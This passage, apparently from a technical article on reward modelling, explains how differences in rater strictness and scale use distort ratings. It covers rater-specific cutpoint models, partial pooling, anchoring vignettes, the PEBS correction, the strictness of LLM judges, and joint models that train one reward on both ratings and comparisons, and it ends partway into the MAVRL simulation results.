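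The instructions affect the result. An annotator in a minority who follows the guideline of Liu, Pan and colleagues should grade against their own preference, because the guideline asks about other people. Annotators without that guideline, such as those who graded the HelpSteer2 pairs, were asked only which response was better and by how much. The soft-label loss had the lowest average in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, but it used shares that nobody had mentioned to the annotators.

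## What if raters use the scale differently?

The threshold models described so far give every rater the same cutpoints, but one person's 4 may be another person's 3. Suppose a lenient rater has the cutpoints from the earlier worked example, −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, and a strict rater has each of them 1.5 higher. Response A has a reward of 0.8, and a better response, B, has a reward of 2.0. The ordered logit gives these average ratings:

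| Response | Reward | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 3.33 | 2.43 |
| B | 2.0 | 4.01 | 3.15 |

If the lenient rater judges only A and the strict rater judges only B, A averages 3.33 and B averages 3.15, even though B is the better response. More ratings from the same two people would make the wrong order look more certain. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for leaderboards, where a chatbot scored by a lenient judge can outrank one scored by a strict judge.

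The harm this does depends on how responses are assigned to raters. If each response goes to one of the two raters at random, the long-run averages are 2.88 for A and 3.58 for B, which is the right order. Strictness then acts as extra noise. In this example, it widens the spread of error by about 8%, and a model with shared cutpoints shrinks its rewards by about as much. The harm is greater when assignment depends on content. If the strict raters are engineers who get most of the coding questions, a reward model can learn to give lower rewards to answers containing code.

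### Habits other than strictness

Survey researchers have long known that people also differ in how much of the scale they use. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, mention respondents who use only the middle of the scale, or only its upper or lower end. To correct for this in a customer satisfaction survey, they gave each respondent a separate shift and stretch of the scale. The corrected ratings were more closely related to what customers bought, which is good evidence that the correction removed respondents' answering habits and kept their opinions.

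In a threshold model, a rater who favours the middle of the scale has widely spaced cutpoints, and a rater who favours the ends has closely spaced ones. The next table shows the chances of each rating for response A from three raters with the same centre, 0.25, but with cutpoints spaced 0.75, 1.5 or 3 apart.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the ends (0.75) | 16% | 13% | 17% | 18% | 36% |
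| Typical (1.5) | 6% | 16% | 34% | 30% | 15% |
| Favours the middle (3) | 1% | 11% | 61% | 26% | 2% |

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) looked for these habits in OpenAI's data, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Most of the raters gave many 7s. Three were consistently lenient and three mostly strict, and one of the strict raters also strongly favoured the middle of the scale. The paper links favouring the middle to closely spaced cutpoints in one passage and to widely spaced ones in another, but wide spacing is correct, as the table shows.

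A rater's habits can also change while they are rating. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) list learning, fatigue and adaptation as reasons. They add that raters may implicitly compare each item with the one before it, so an average answer can look poor after an excellent one.

### Models with rater-specific cutpoints

The simplest correction gives each rater j a single shift, bⱼ, which is positive for a strict rater:

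P(y ≤ k) = F(ψₖ + bⱼ − r).

In the opening example, the lenient rater has b = 0 and the strict one has b = 1.5. Educational testers use the same shift in an adjacent-category model, the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. That model usually also has a term for each scoring criterion, because high marks may be harder to get for accuracy than for clarity.

A second parameter, aⱼ, stretches or compresses the spacing:

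ψⱼₖ = bⱼ + aⱼψₖ.

The rater above who favours the middle has a = 2, and the one who favours the ends has a = 0.5. Raters may also differ in their noise scale sⱼ, which gives

P(y ≤ k) = F((bⱼ + aⱼψₖ − r)/sⱼ).

A rater with a large stretch aⱼ gives many 3s whatever the response, but their impressions may still follow the reward closely. If the noise sⱼ is large, the impressions themselves are unreliable, so the ratings depend less on the reward. To tell the two apart, a developer needs that rater's scores for responses whose rewards vary widely.

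Some habits fit neither a shift nor a stretch. Someone who reserves the 5 for near-perfect work but is otherwise typical might have cutpoints at −2, −0.5, 1 and 5. The most flexible model therefore lets every cutpoint vary from rater to rater, around values typical of the group:

ψⱼ₁ ~ Normal(m₁, v₁) and log(ψⱼₖ − ψⱼ,ₖ₋₁) ~ Normal(mₖ, vₖ).

As before, the logarithm keeps the cutpoints in order. The group's means m and variances v form a shared prior, which training estimates from all the raters. On a five-point scale, 1,000 raters have 4,000 cutpoints, compared with 1,000 parameters in the shift model. Without the prior, many of those cutpoints would have no finite estimate, because many raters leave at least one category unused. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's model is similarly flexible but uses the adjacent-category form, with a strictness for each rater and separate constants for that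 rater's categories.

Drift requires parameters that depend on the order of the ratings. Mignemi and colleagues let a rater's bias towards the current item depend on the quality of the previous one. In a threshold model this would be

bⱼ(t) = bⱼ + cⱼ r(t − 1),

where r(t − 1) is the reward of the response that the person rated just before. With cⱼ = 0.3, the cutpoints are 0.6 higher after a response with a reward of 2 than after one with a reward of 0. Their model also lets each rater's ability to tell good items from bad ones change smoothly over the sequence, as it might with practice or tiredness. A developer can fit such a model only if the dataset records the order in which people worked. Showing each rater the responses in a different random order is cheaper, and it stops contrast effects from consistently favouring the same responses.

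### Raters with few ratings

A developer could estimate each rater's strictness separately, but a person who has rated three responses may simply have been unlucky with them. Ignoring rater identity avoids this error and leaves real strictness uncorrected. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each rater's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there are fewer ratings behind it. For a shift, the weight on the rater's own data is approximately

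weight = B / (B + V),

where B is the variance of strictness between raters and V is the squared standard error of this rater's own estimate.

Suppose strictness has a standard deviation of 0.75 across raters, so B is 0.56. One rating of a response like A carries enough information to make V about 3.2 divided by the number of ratings, provided that the rewards are already well known. For a rater whose own data suggest a shift of 1.5 above average, partial pooling gives these estimates:

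| Ratings from this person | Standard error | Weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.42 |

The shared prior on cutpoints has the same effect automatically, but it corrects too little for unusual raters who have given few ratings. If the rater in the first row really is 1.5 stricter than average, the model corrects for only a third of the difference. The method also needs enough raters to estimate B. For panels of about five, Mignemi and colleagues advise against estimating the distribution of raters and instead place an independent prior on each rater.

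### Strict raters or worse responses?

Low ratings can mean a strict rater or poor responses. In the shift model, rating probabilities depend only on ψₖ + bⱼ − r. If nobody else rates a person's responses and each response has its own free reward, adding 1 to that person's strictness bⱼ and to each of those rewards r leaves every probability unchanged. Collecting more ratings under these conditions can't distinguish a strict rater from poor responses.

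Having raters score some of the same responses solves the problem. If two people rate the same 50 responses, the quality of the responses is the same for both, so any consistent difference between their ratings comes from the raters. Not every pair of raters has to share responses. If Ann and Ben share some, and Ben and Carla share others, the model can compare Ann with Carla through Ben, though the errors of the two comparisons add up. But a chain of shared responses must connect every rater to every other. Collecting several ratings of each response doesn't guarantee this. If two teams rate separate sets of responses, nothing connects the teams, even if three people rate each response.

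A reward model reduces the need for raters to judge the same responses, because it gives similar rewards to similar texts. Two raters who judged different but similar responses can then be compared, though the comparison is only as good as the model's predictions. If one rater's conversations contain subtle errors that the model misses, that rater's low ratings will look like strictness. Assigning responses at random protects against this, since over many responses each rater sees about the same average quality.

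Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's results show how easy it is to misread corrections for rater habits. In the raw averages, two models trained without human feedback led the ranking of summarisers. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback came first, ahead even of summaries written by people. The paper concludes that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater lowered the scores of all the systems together. Differences in strictness are therefore unlikely to have changed the ranking. A more likely cause is that the paper fits a separate model to each system, because a joint model could not be estimated, and separate fits allow the zero point of the scale to differ between systems.

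#### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, deliberately create the overlap. Respondents interpret the same question differently, and nobody can rate another person's health or political freedom as that person experiences it. So each respondent rates their own situation and then, on the same scale, several hypothetical people described in short vignettes.

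*Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives examples from health research, where respondents rate difficulty in moving around on a scale from none to extreme. One vignette describes Paul, who runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer. Another describes Mary, who jogs 4 km twice a week and has no trouble walking. Everyone reads the same description of Mary, so if one respondent reports no difficulty for her and another reports some, their cutpoints must differ. The analyst can then adjust their self-ratings for the difference.

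The adjustment assumes that everyone understands the vignette as describing the same level of health, which the course notes *Anchoring Vignettes* call vignette equivalence. It also assumes that people apply the same cutpoints to the vignettes as to themselves. This second assumption is easier to accept in reward learning, because the anchors can be ordinary chatbot responses mixed in with the others. A developer could have every rater score the same 20 responses, chosen to range from terrible to excellent so that they provide information about all the cutpoints.

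### When people disagree about what is good

With rater-specific cutpoints, we assume that everyone perceives the same reward but reports it differently. Under that assumption, a response with a higher reward gets a higher average rating from every rater, however strict the rater is and however the cutpoints are spaced. If one person reliably rates a short answer above a long one and another reliably does the opposite, no choice of cutpoints can explain both.

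Suppose the first person values the short answer at 2 and the long answer at 0, and the second person values them the other way around. The best shared reward is about 1 for both answers. Neither person is strict or lenient, so the shifts stay at zero and the model treats the disagreement as noise. A reward model trained this way gives no weight to length, although length matters to both people.

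Mignemi and colleagues add a separate bias for each rater-subject pair, which they can estimate because each rater scores several aspects of each subject. This represents disagreement better than treating it as noise does. But the biases average to zero around one shared quality, so a minority's view still counts as error in the model. Developers who want to know what different groups value need a separate reward for each group.

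Some disagreement is indistinguishable from strictness. A person who thinks every response is 1.5 worse gives the same ratings as a person who shares the common view but has cutpoints 1.5 higher. This doesn't affect the order of responses, but it matters if the developer wants to know whether a response is acceptable. In that case, a developer who corrects for strictness is deciding to treat the stricter person's standard as a habit to be removed.

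### One person's comparisons

Constant strictness has no effect when the same person compares two responses. If rater j lowers every impression by bⱼ, the difference between the impressions is

(r(A) − bⱼ) − (r(B) − bⱼ) = r(A) − r(B).

Both raters in the opening example would therefore prefer B to A with probability σ(1.2), or 0.77. The spacing of their rating cutpoints also has no effect, because they don't use those cutpoints to choose the better response. Graded comparisons remove the effect of strictness too, but people may still differ in how readily they answer "much better". The model of Afsharrad and colleagues uses the same cutpoints for everybody, so it can't correct for this difference.

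Differences in reliability remain. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker s a slope βₛ between −1 and 1:

P(worker s prefers A) = σ(βₛ(r(A) − r(B))).

At a slope of 0.5, the chance of preferring B to A falls from 0.77 to 0.65. At a slope of 0, the worker answers at random. As with ratings, the data don't determine the unit of reward, so the paper fixes the spread of the rewards at 1. The paper calls a worker with a slope of −1 "adversarial", but someone who sincerely values the opposite qualities would get the same slope as someone who deliberately gives wrong answers. This again shows the limits of the shared-reward assumption.

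*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gives some evidence that modelling annotators separately improves a ranking. On questions about mental healthcare with five possible answers, a plain Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked last the answer that the question's author favoured. When the model included an offset and a slope for each annotator, that answer always ranked in the top three. The paper calls this measure not ideal, since the author's choice is only one more opinion.

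#### Can ratings on unknown scales still help?

A rater's strictness doesn't change the order of their scores, so some researchers keep only the order and discard the scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, show that this can lose useful information even when raters' scales are almost arbitrary. In their example, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer gives better items higher scores, but their scales are otherwise arbitrary, and an adversary may even have chosen them. Ratings can still identify the better item more reliably than a coin toss, while rankings can't, because a ranking of one item contains no information.

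Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better item an 8 and the worse one a 7, and the strict reviewer would give them a 3 and a 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 8 and 1, so the better item scores 7 points higher. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 3 and 7, so the better item scores 4 points lower. Always picking the item with the higher score is therefore right half the time. Picking it with a probability that grows with the gap, say 0.5 plus a twentieth of the gap, is right with probability 0.85 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, which averages 0.575.

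The method works for any pair of increasing scales. A gap is positive when the better item has the higher score. Each reviewer would score the better item higher, here by 1 and 2 points. The two possible gaps, here 7 and −4, always add up to the sum of these differences. This sum is positive, so if one gap is negative, the other is positive and larger in size. A rule that relies more on large gaps than on small ones must therefore be right more than half the time.

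The advantage of ratings over rankings may be tiny, and the argument assumes that reviewers make no random errors. It also relies on a case set up so that rankings carry no information. Either reviewer could have settled which item was better by looking at both. The result matters most for data from many people who each rated very few items, where their cutpoints can't be learned but random assignment still makes the scores informative.

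### PEBS, a linear correction for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling to a reward model's output. The method is not an ordinal model and has no cutpoints. It treats scores from 0 to 100 as numbers and gives each person a straight line from reward to score:

score = αⱼ r + βⱼ + error.

The slope αⱼ is the number of points that person j adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset βⱼ is the score that person gives to a response with a reward of zero. PEBS first fits each person's line by least squares, then moves the slope and the offset towards the group's values using the weight formula above. It doesn't change the reward model.

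Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to several chatbots and scored the responses. The reward model was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the participants' pooled preferences. The correction covered the 1,394 people who each gave at least six scores. The table shows its error in predicting scores not used in the fitting.

| Method | Error (points) | Change |
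|---|---|---|
| Reward model's output, uncorrected | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | baseline |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from giving each person their own line, and pooling adds 0.4 points. Correcting only the offset lowers the error by 7.46%, and an offset correction helps even if the rewards are scrambled, so PEBS mainly corrects for some people giving higher scores than others. Pooling helps more for people with few scores. Separate lines need about 20 scores per person to match the common line, while PEBS beats it from five. With about three scores per person, PEBS does worse than the common line, so Raj recommends using it only from five. Overall, PEBS helped 72% of people and hurt 28%.

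The reward model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction. The figure didn't change because a straight line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, and only one person had a negative slope. PEBS improved the average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out comparisons by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. This gain must come from the slopes, because offsets cancel when one person compares two responses. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of people with unusual offsets.

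#### Is the offset really strictness?

PRISM participants scored responses in their own conversations, so their scores can be compared mainly through the reward model. A low offset could mean that a person is strict, or that the reward model overrates the answers to that person's questions. When Raj left out whole conversations instead of random scores, the gain fell from 8.58% to 5.88%, so part of the original gain seems to come from particular conversations rather than from the person. When he fitted the lines to each person's earlier scores and predicted the later ones, the gain was 7.55%, which suggests that rating habits were fairly stable over the period. Raj also reports that slopes vary on PRISM mostly because people value different things. A per-person line can still improve predictions, but it can't show which qualities a person values.

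A second dataset, PluriHarms, has 15,000 harm ratings by 100 people on 150 prompts, which is enough for every person to have rated every prompt. Differences in the prompts therefore can't explain differences between raters, and PEBS still reduced the error by 9.66%. This is the better evidence that PEBS corrects for these differences between raters.

#### Failures on some base models

On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried, including one from the Llama family. The failures came on HelpSteer2, which is released without annotator identities, so Raj treated its five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B and, in a single inconclusive run, by 20% for Mistral-Small-22B. It raised the error by 171% for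 Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. These last two models predicted nearly the same coherence for every response, and one can't fit a reliable slope to predictions that barely vary. Raj presents this as a pattern and doesn't claim to have shown the cause. Since attributes are not people, the failures show more about the method's sensitivity to the reward model than about human raters.

Short scales are a clearer limit. Raj's formula for predicting the gain from a small pilot sample was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets. But on MultiPref, where people answered on a five-point scale, it predicted a gain of 18% and the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes this to ordinal answers violating the assumption that effects are normally distributed. An ordered logit with a shift and a stretch for each rater would be the natural counterpart for such data.

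### How strict are AI judges?

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these models can differ in strictness much more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Yet every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Correlation doesn't change when a model subtracts 100 points from every essay, so a developer who selects models by correlation won't notice how strict they are.

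On four sets of English essays, the strictest and most lenient of eleven AI judges differed by 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Eleven judges tend to span a wider range than two, but even after allowing for that, the spread in strictness was 8 to 15 times as large for the AI judges as for the human raters.

Strictness also depends on the instructions. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) finds that switching between two scoring protocols moved the average scores of four AI raters by 22 to 46 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift varied so much between raters that a strictness ranking under one protocol doesn't hold under the other.

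#### Strictness that varies with content

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a scale of strictness built from human ratings of hate speech. They fixed the scores of 70 comments at the values estimated from human ratings, so that strictness had the same zero point for people and language models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate statistical models to human and AI raters of summaries, so a strictness of 0.5 in one fit may not equal 0.5 in the other.

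All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to do so less readily (r = 0.52). But a single shift per model did not fully describe how the models rated. When Sachdeva and Boudol let strictness vary with the group a comment targeted, 82 of 126 adjustments were statistically significant. For example, all nine models had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful when it targeted Muslims. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful categories.

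Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the category constants from the models' own ratings. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the constants were out of order, so some middle categories were never the most likely answer. The models still agreed well with one another on most questions, so agreement alone doesn't show that a scale is working. The dataset's creators had already reduced the genocide question to two categories because people's ratings had a similar problem.

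#### Correcting a judge with anchor essays

Sunkavalli tried to correct the AI judges with anchor essays, which people had already scored, much as survey researchers use vignettes. Without correction, the judges' average error was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average deviation reduced it to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Also stretching the scores reduced it to 154 with 100 anchors, though the further improvement could be due to chance. A more flexible correction, which matched the whole distribution of scores, overfitted and gave an error of 178.

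The remaining error is large because judges disagree about individual essays. Differences in strictness made up 16.7% of the variation in scores. Disagreement about particular essays made up another 14.3%, and no shift can remove that part. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces only the variation between repetitions, which was 7.8%.

A new version of a model can amount to a new rater. Strictness shifted in all five version changes that Sunkavalli examined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A developer who upgraded the judge midway through a project would see scores suddenly shift even if quality had not changed. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions reliably detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

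## How can ratings and comparisons train one reward model?

A rater's strictness distorts ratings but cancels out when the rater compares two responses. Ratings are still useful because they can show whether a response is any good, which comparisons can't. Some datasets, such as HelpSteer2, contain both kinds of judgment, and a joint model trains one reward model on both.

The joint model puts two familiar formulas side by side, each with its own noise scale:

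P(y ≤ k) = F((ψₖ − r)/s) for ratings

P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ) for comparisons.

The function r is the same in both. The model also assumes that, given the rewards, the errors in different judgments are independent. The probability of the whole dataset is then the product of the probabilities of the individual judgments, and taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

loss = Σ over ratings of −log P(rating given) + Σ over comparisons of −log P(choice made).

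Responses A and B from the last section have rewards of 0.8 and 2.0. The cutpoints are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, and both noise scales are 1. If one person gives A a 3 and another prefers B to A, the rating loss is 1.09 and the comparison loss is 0.26. The gradient on A's reward is 0.24 from the rating and 0.23 from the comparison, so the two judgments lower it about equally. The comparison also raises B's reward.

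### The training loop

Each training step draws a batch of ratings and a batch of comparisons. The network computes a reward for every response in both batches, and the two formulas turn these rewards into losses. Gradient descent on the summed loss updates the network's weights, the noise scale s and the gaps between cutpoints. Training log s instead of s keeps the noise scale positive.

Training code usually averages the loss over a batch. With 90,000 comparisons and 10,000 ratings, adding the average losses for the two datasets makes each rating count nine times as much as each comparison, which can change the result. Multiplying each average by the size of its dataset before adding them counts every judgment once, as the joint likelihood does.

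### What each kind of data determines

Comparisons alone determine reward differences in units of τ, and ratings alone determine distances between rewards and cutpoints in units of s. Like ratings alone, the joint model does not determine the level or unit of reward. For example, doubling r, the cutpoints, s and τ together changes no probability. A developer can fix both the level and the unit by setting the lowest cutpoint to 0 and τ to 1.

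With τ fixed, the data can determine s. Suppose people choose B over A 77% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 1.2. When people rate the responses, 47.5% give A at least a 4, and 62.2% give B at least a 4. The log-odds of these ratings are −0.1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.6. The ordered logit predicts a difference of 1.2/s, so s is 2, which means ratings are twice as noisy as comparisons.

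This calculation needs both kinds of judgment for the same responses. If people rated one set of responses and compared another, and every response had its own free reward, one could halve the rewards, cutpoints and noise scale of the rated set without changing any predicted rating or comparison, so the data would not identify s. A network links the two sets by giving similar responses similar rewards, but the estimate of s then depends on how well the network generalises. Overfitting also distorts the estimate, because a network that memorises its comparisons exaggerates reward differences, and s has to grow to keep the predicted ratings realistic. This makes ratings look noisier than they are.

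#### A free constant for each prompt

Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change how those responses compare, so comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this for the Bradley-Terry model. The constant doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the best response is good enough.

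Ratings can determine these constants, because a rating depends on the distance between a reward and the cutpoints. This works only if raters apply the same cutpoints to every prompt. In the next table, the noise scales are 1 and the rewards of the two responses to each prompt differ by 2. The last column assumes that raters lower all their cutpoints by 3 for the hard prompt, because they expect less.

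| Prompt | Rewards | Better response wins | Rated 4 or 5, same cutpoints | Rated 4 or 5, lower cutpoints for the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 and 2 | 88% | 27% and 73% | 27% and 73% |
| Hard | −3 and −1 | 88% | 2% and 12% | 27% and 73% |

If raters use the same cutpoints for both prompts, their ratings show that both responses to the hard prompt are poor. If they use lower cutpoints for the hard prompt, the two prompts produce identical data, and a joint model would give their responses identical rewards. Even when the cutpoints are stable, estimating a prompt's constant from ten ratings gives a standard error of about 0.6, as it does for a rater's strictness. When each prompt has few ratings, most of the information about its level has to come from similar prompts.

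Researchers who study image quality face the same difficulty, because people usually compare distorted versions of one picture. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) merged four datasets with over 4,000 images by collecting extra comparisons between images from different datasets. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) includes the undistorted original of each scene as a reference, so that a score measures how far an image has degraded. Chatbot prompts have no such natural reference, since even a blank answer is worse for some questions than for others.

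### Noise scales as weights

The noise scales also control how much each kind of judgment influences the reward. With noise scale s, the gradient from a rating of k is [P(y > k) − P(y < k)]/s, so its size never exceeds 1/s. For response A, the squared standard error from one rating is 3.2 at s = 1 and 12.6 at s = 2, so developers would need about four times as many ratings at s = 2 for the same precision.

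The weighting is easiest to see if ratings are numbers with normal errors, as in the model of Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*. In the notation used here, their loss for ratings is

Σ (rating − r)² / (2s²),

which they add to the loss for comparisons. Doubling s divides the weight of every rating by four.

Many developers would instead keep s at 1 and multiply the rating loss by a weight w that they choose. This changes how much the ratings influence the result but doesn't correct their scale. In the example where the true s is 2, the ratings with s fixed at 1 fit best when A and B differ by 0.6, while the comparisons fit best at 1.2. Even with unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss gives a difference between these two values. A small w brings it closer to 1.2, but only because the ratings then have little influence.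 When training estimates s, the ratings and comparisons both fit best at 1.2, and both contribute to the estimate.

We can't learn w by gradient descent, because a smaller weight always gives a smaller loss, so w would go to zero. The noise scale s doesn't have this problem, because as s grows, the model predicts increasingly similar ratings for all responses, which fits badly if the ratings really differ.

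A weight chosen by hand is still useful when the independence assumption fails. If one annotator rates a response on five attributes, a single misreading may affect all five ratings, but the likelihood will count them as separate evidence. A developer can try several smaller weights and choose the one whose trained model best predicts new judgments.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a Bradley-Terry loss to squared errors on attribute scores, without weighting either. In the normal-error formula, this is the same as assuming a noise scale of 0.71 points for every attribute. The scales don't conflict, because comparisons and scores train separate output layers on top of a shared network. But the method has no shared reward, so a developer must use the comparison output, the mean of the attribute outputs, or an average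 of the two, even though their units are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues prove that a high comparison output guarantees a minimum average on the attributes, but the guarantee includes an error term that may be large. Sharing features can still help without a common scale. In their experiments with a two-billion-parameter model, training on both kinds of data made the reward model harder to exploit on unfamiliar prompts, even when only the comparison output served as the reward.

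### One impression behind both judgments

The joint model gives each feedback mode an error of its own. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone derives both modes from a single process. A person's impression of each item has a normal error with standard deviation s, so ratings follow the ordered probit. To compare two items, the person picks the one with the better impression. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with standard deviation √2 s, so

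P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 s)).

The comparison noise is thus √2 (about 1.41) times the rating noise, so one parameter serves both modes. Departures from this ratio can be informative. Suppose the errors in raters' impressions have a standard deviation of 1 and their strictness has a standard deviation of 0.75. Ratings then have a spread of 1.25 around the reward, because they include strictness. The spread for comparisons is still 1.41, because strictness cancels when one person judges both items, so the ratio falls to 1.13.

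Mikhailiuk and colleagues multiply the rating noise by a constant instead of imposing the ratio. They estimate this constant separately for each dataset because laboratories use different scales and procedures. They also treat ratings as a continuous, linear function of quality, so their model has no cutpoints. One unit of quality is the difference at which 75% of people choose the better image. At two units, 91% do.

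Under the single-impression account, the independence assumption fails when someone rates A and B and then compares them from the same two impressions. A person who gave A a 4 and B a 2 will always prefer A, so the comparison adds nothing, but the joint likelihood still counts it as new evidence. Asking different people for the ratings and the comparisons avoids this.

#### Why logistic errors don't quite fit together

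If each impression has a standard logistic error instead, ratings follow the ordered logit. One might expect comparisons to follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the difference between two logistic errors is not itself logistic. Write d for r(A) − r(B). For a given error e in the impression of A, the chance that B's impression is lower is σ(d + e), and averaging this over the possible values of e gives

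P(A beats B) = e^d (e^d − 1 − d) / (e^d − 1)²,

where the e in this formula is the constant 2.718. At d = 1, the probability is 0.661, while a Bradley-Terry model with τ = √2 gives 0.670. The two curves never differ by more than about 0.01, which is too little to matter for most human data. Their tails differ more in relative terms. At d = 8, the worse item wins 0.24% of the time under the exact formula and 0.35% under Bradley-Terry.

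*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows exactly if each impression has an error from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. But ratings would then follow a skewed threshold model rather than an ordered logit. Combining the ordered logit with Bradley-Terry therefore means assuming separate errors for ratings and comparisons.

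### Gaussian-process versions in robotics

Roboticists built joint models of this kind before researchers applied the method to large neural networks. They used Gaussian processes, which fit a flexible function to a few data points and estimate how uncertain the fit is. Kupcsik and colleagues taught a robot arm to hand a water bottle to an approaching person. After a handover, the person could score it from 1 to 10 or compare it with another, and the robot used the learned reward to choose seven settings, including the stiffness of the arm. The loss stays convex when ratings are added to the comparisons, so it has no false local minima. Their method can also estimate both noise scales by choosing the values that make the observed feedback most probable.

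Their model treats the scores as numbers, whereas *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used cutpoints to learn how people like to walk in a powered exoskeleton. After trying a gait, the wearer rated it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good" and could also compare it with the previous one. The likelihood is that of the joint model above, with a logistic function for both kinds of feedback. The algorithm stopped proposing gaits whose reward was probably below the lowest cutpoint, a safeguard that comparisons alone could not have provided.

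Li and colleagues fixed the cutpoints and noise scales in advance because estimating them during the experiment would have taken too much computation. In simulations, they made ratings noisier than comparisons, reasoning that a person must remember every earlier gait to rate consistently but only the last one to compare. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and they list the noise in ratings as a question for future work.

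Three people each tried 40 gaits, the last ten of which served as a test. Most predicted ratings were within one category of the actual rating. That is easy to achieve, since the researchers avoided gaits they expected to be "very bad", and always predicting "neutral" would be within one category of every rating except "very bad". The researchers didn't train a model on ratings or comparisons alone, so we can't tell what combining them added.

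### MAVRL and four kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies the joint likelihood to neural networks and extends it to four kinds of feedback. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with parameter β = 1/τ, and ratings follow the ordered logit with s = 1. For demonstrations, the chance that an expert takes an action rises with the action's long-run value. For stops, the chance that a supervisor interrupts the agent rises as serious mistakes accumulate.

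#### Variational training

For each situation and action, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over rewards. Each training step draws random rewards from these distributions, adds them up over a segment, and calculates how probable the feedback would be. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard normal, which stops the rewards from growing without limit and leaves large variances where the data provide little information. This technique, called variational inference, approximates the range of reward functions that fit the data. A second network estimates the long-run values of actions, which are needed to learn from demonstrations and stops. Another penalty keeps those values consistent with the rewards.

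Baur and colleagues emphasise that nobody has to set weights for the different kinds of feedback. The noise parameters determine the weights instead, but in the experiments the researchers supplied those parameters. Their simulated comparisons have a noise scale of 0.2 and their ratings a noise scale of 1, both in units of reward per step, and the reward model used the correct values. The printed objective also sets weights implicitly, because it averages the loss within each kind of feedback. One demonstration would then carry as much total weight as 25 comparisons. One set of experiments included an option for importance weighting, which may correct for this.

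The paper is inconsistent about whether the model learned its cutpoints. One passage lists them among the learned parameters, but the printed algorithm never updates them, and another passage describes inferring them as optional. If the cutpoints were fixed at the values used to simulate the ratings, the experiments didn't test whether the model can estimate them, which is one of the harder parts of using real ratings.

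#### Results in simulation

All the feedback came from simulated people whose behaviour matched the likelihoods' assumptions. For ratings, the simulator set four cutpoints that divided the segments' true returns into five equal groups, then drew each rating from an ordered logit. The tests covered three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for a policy trained on the true reward.

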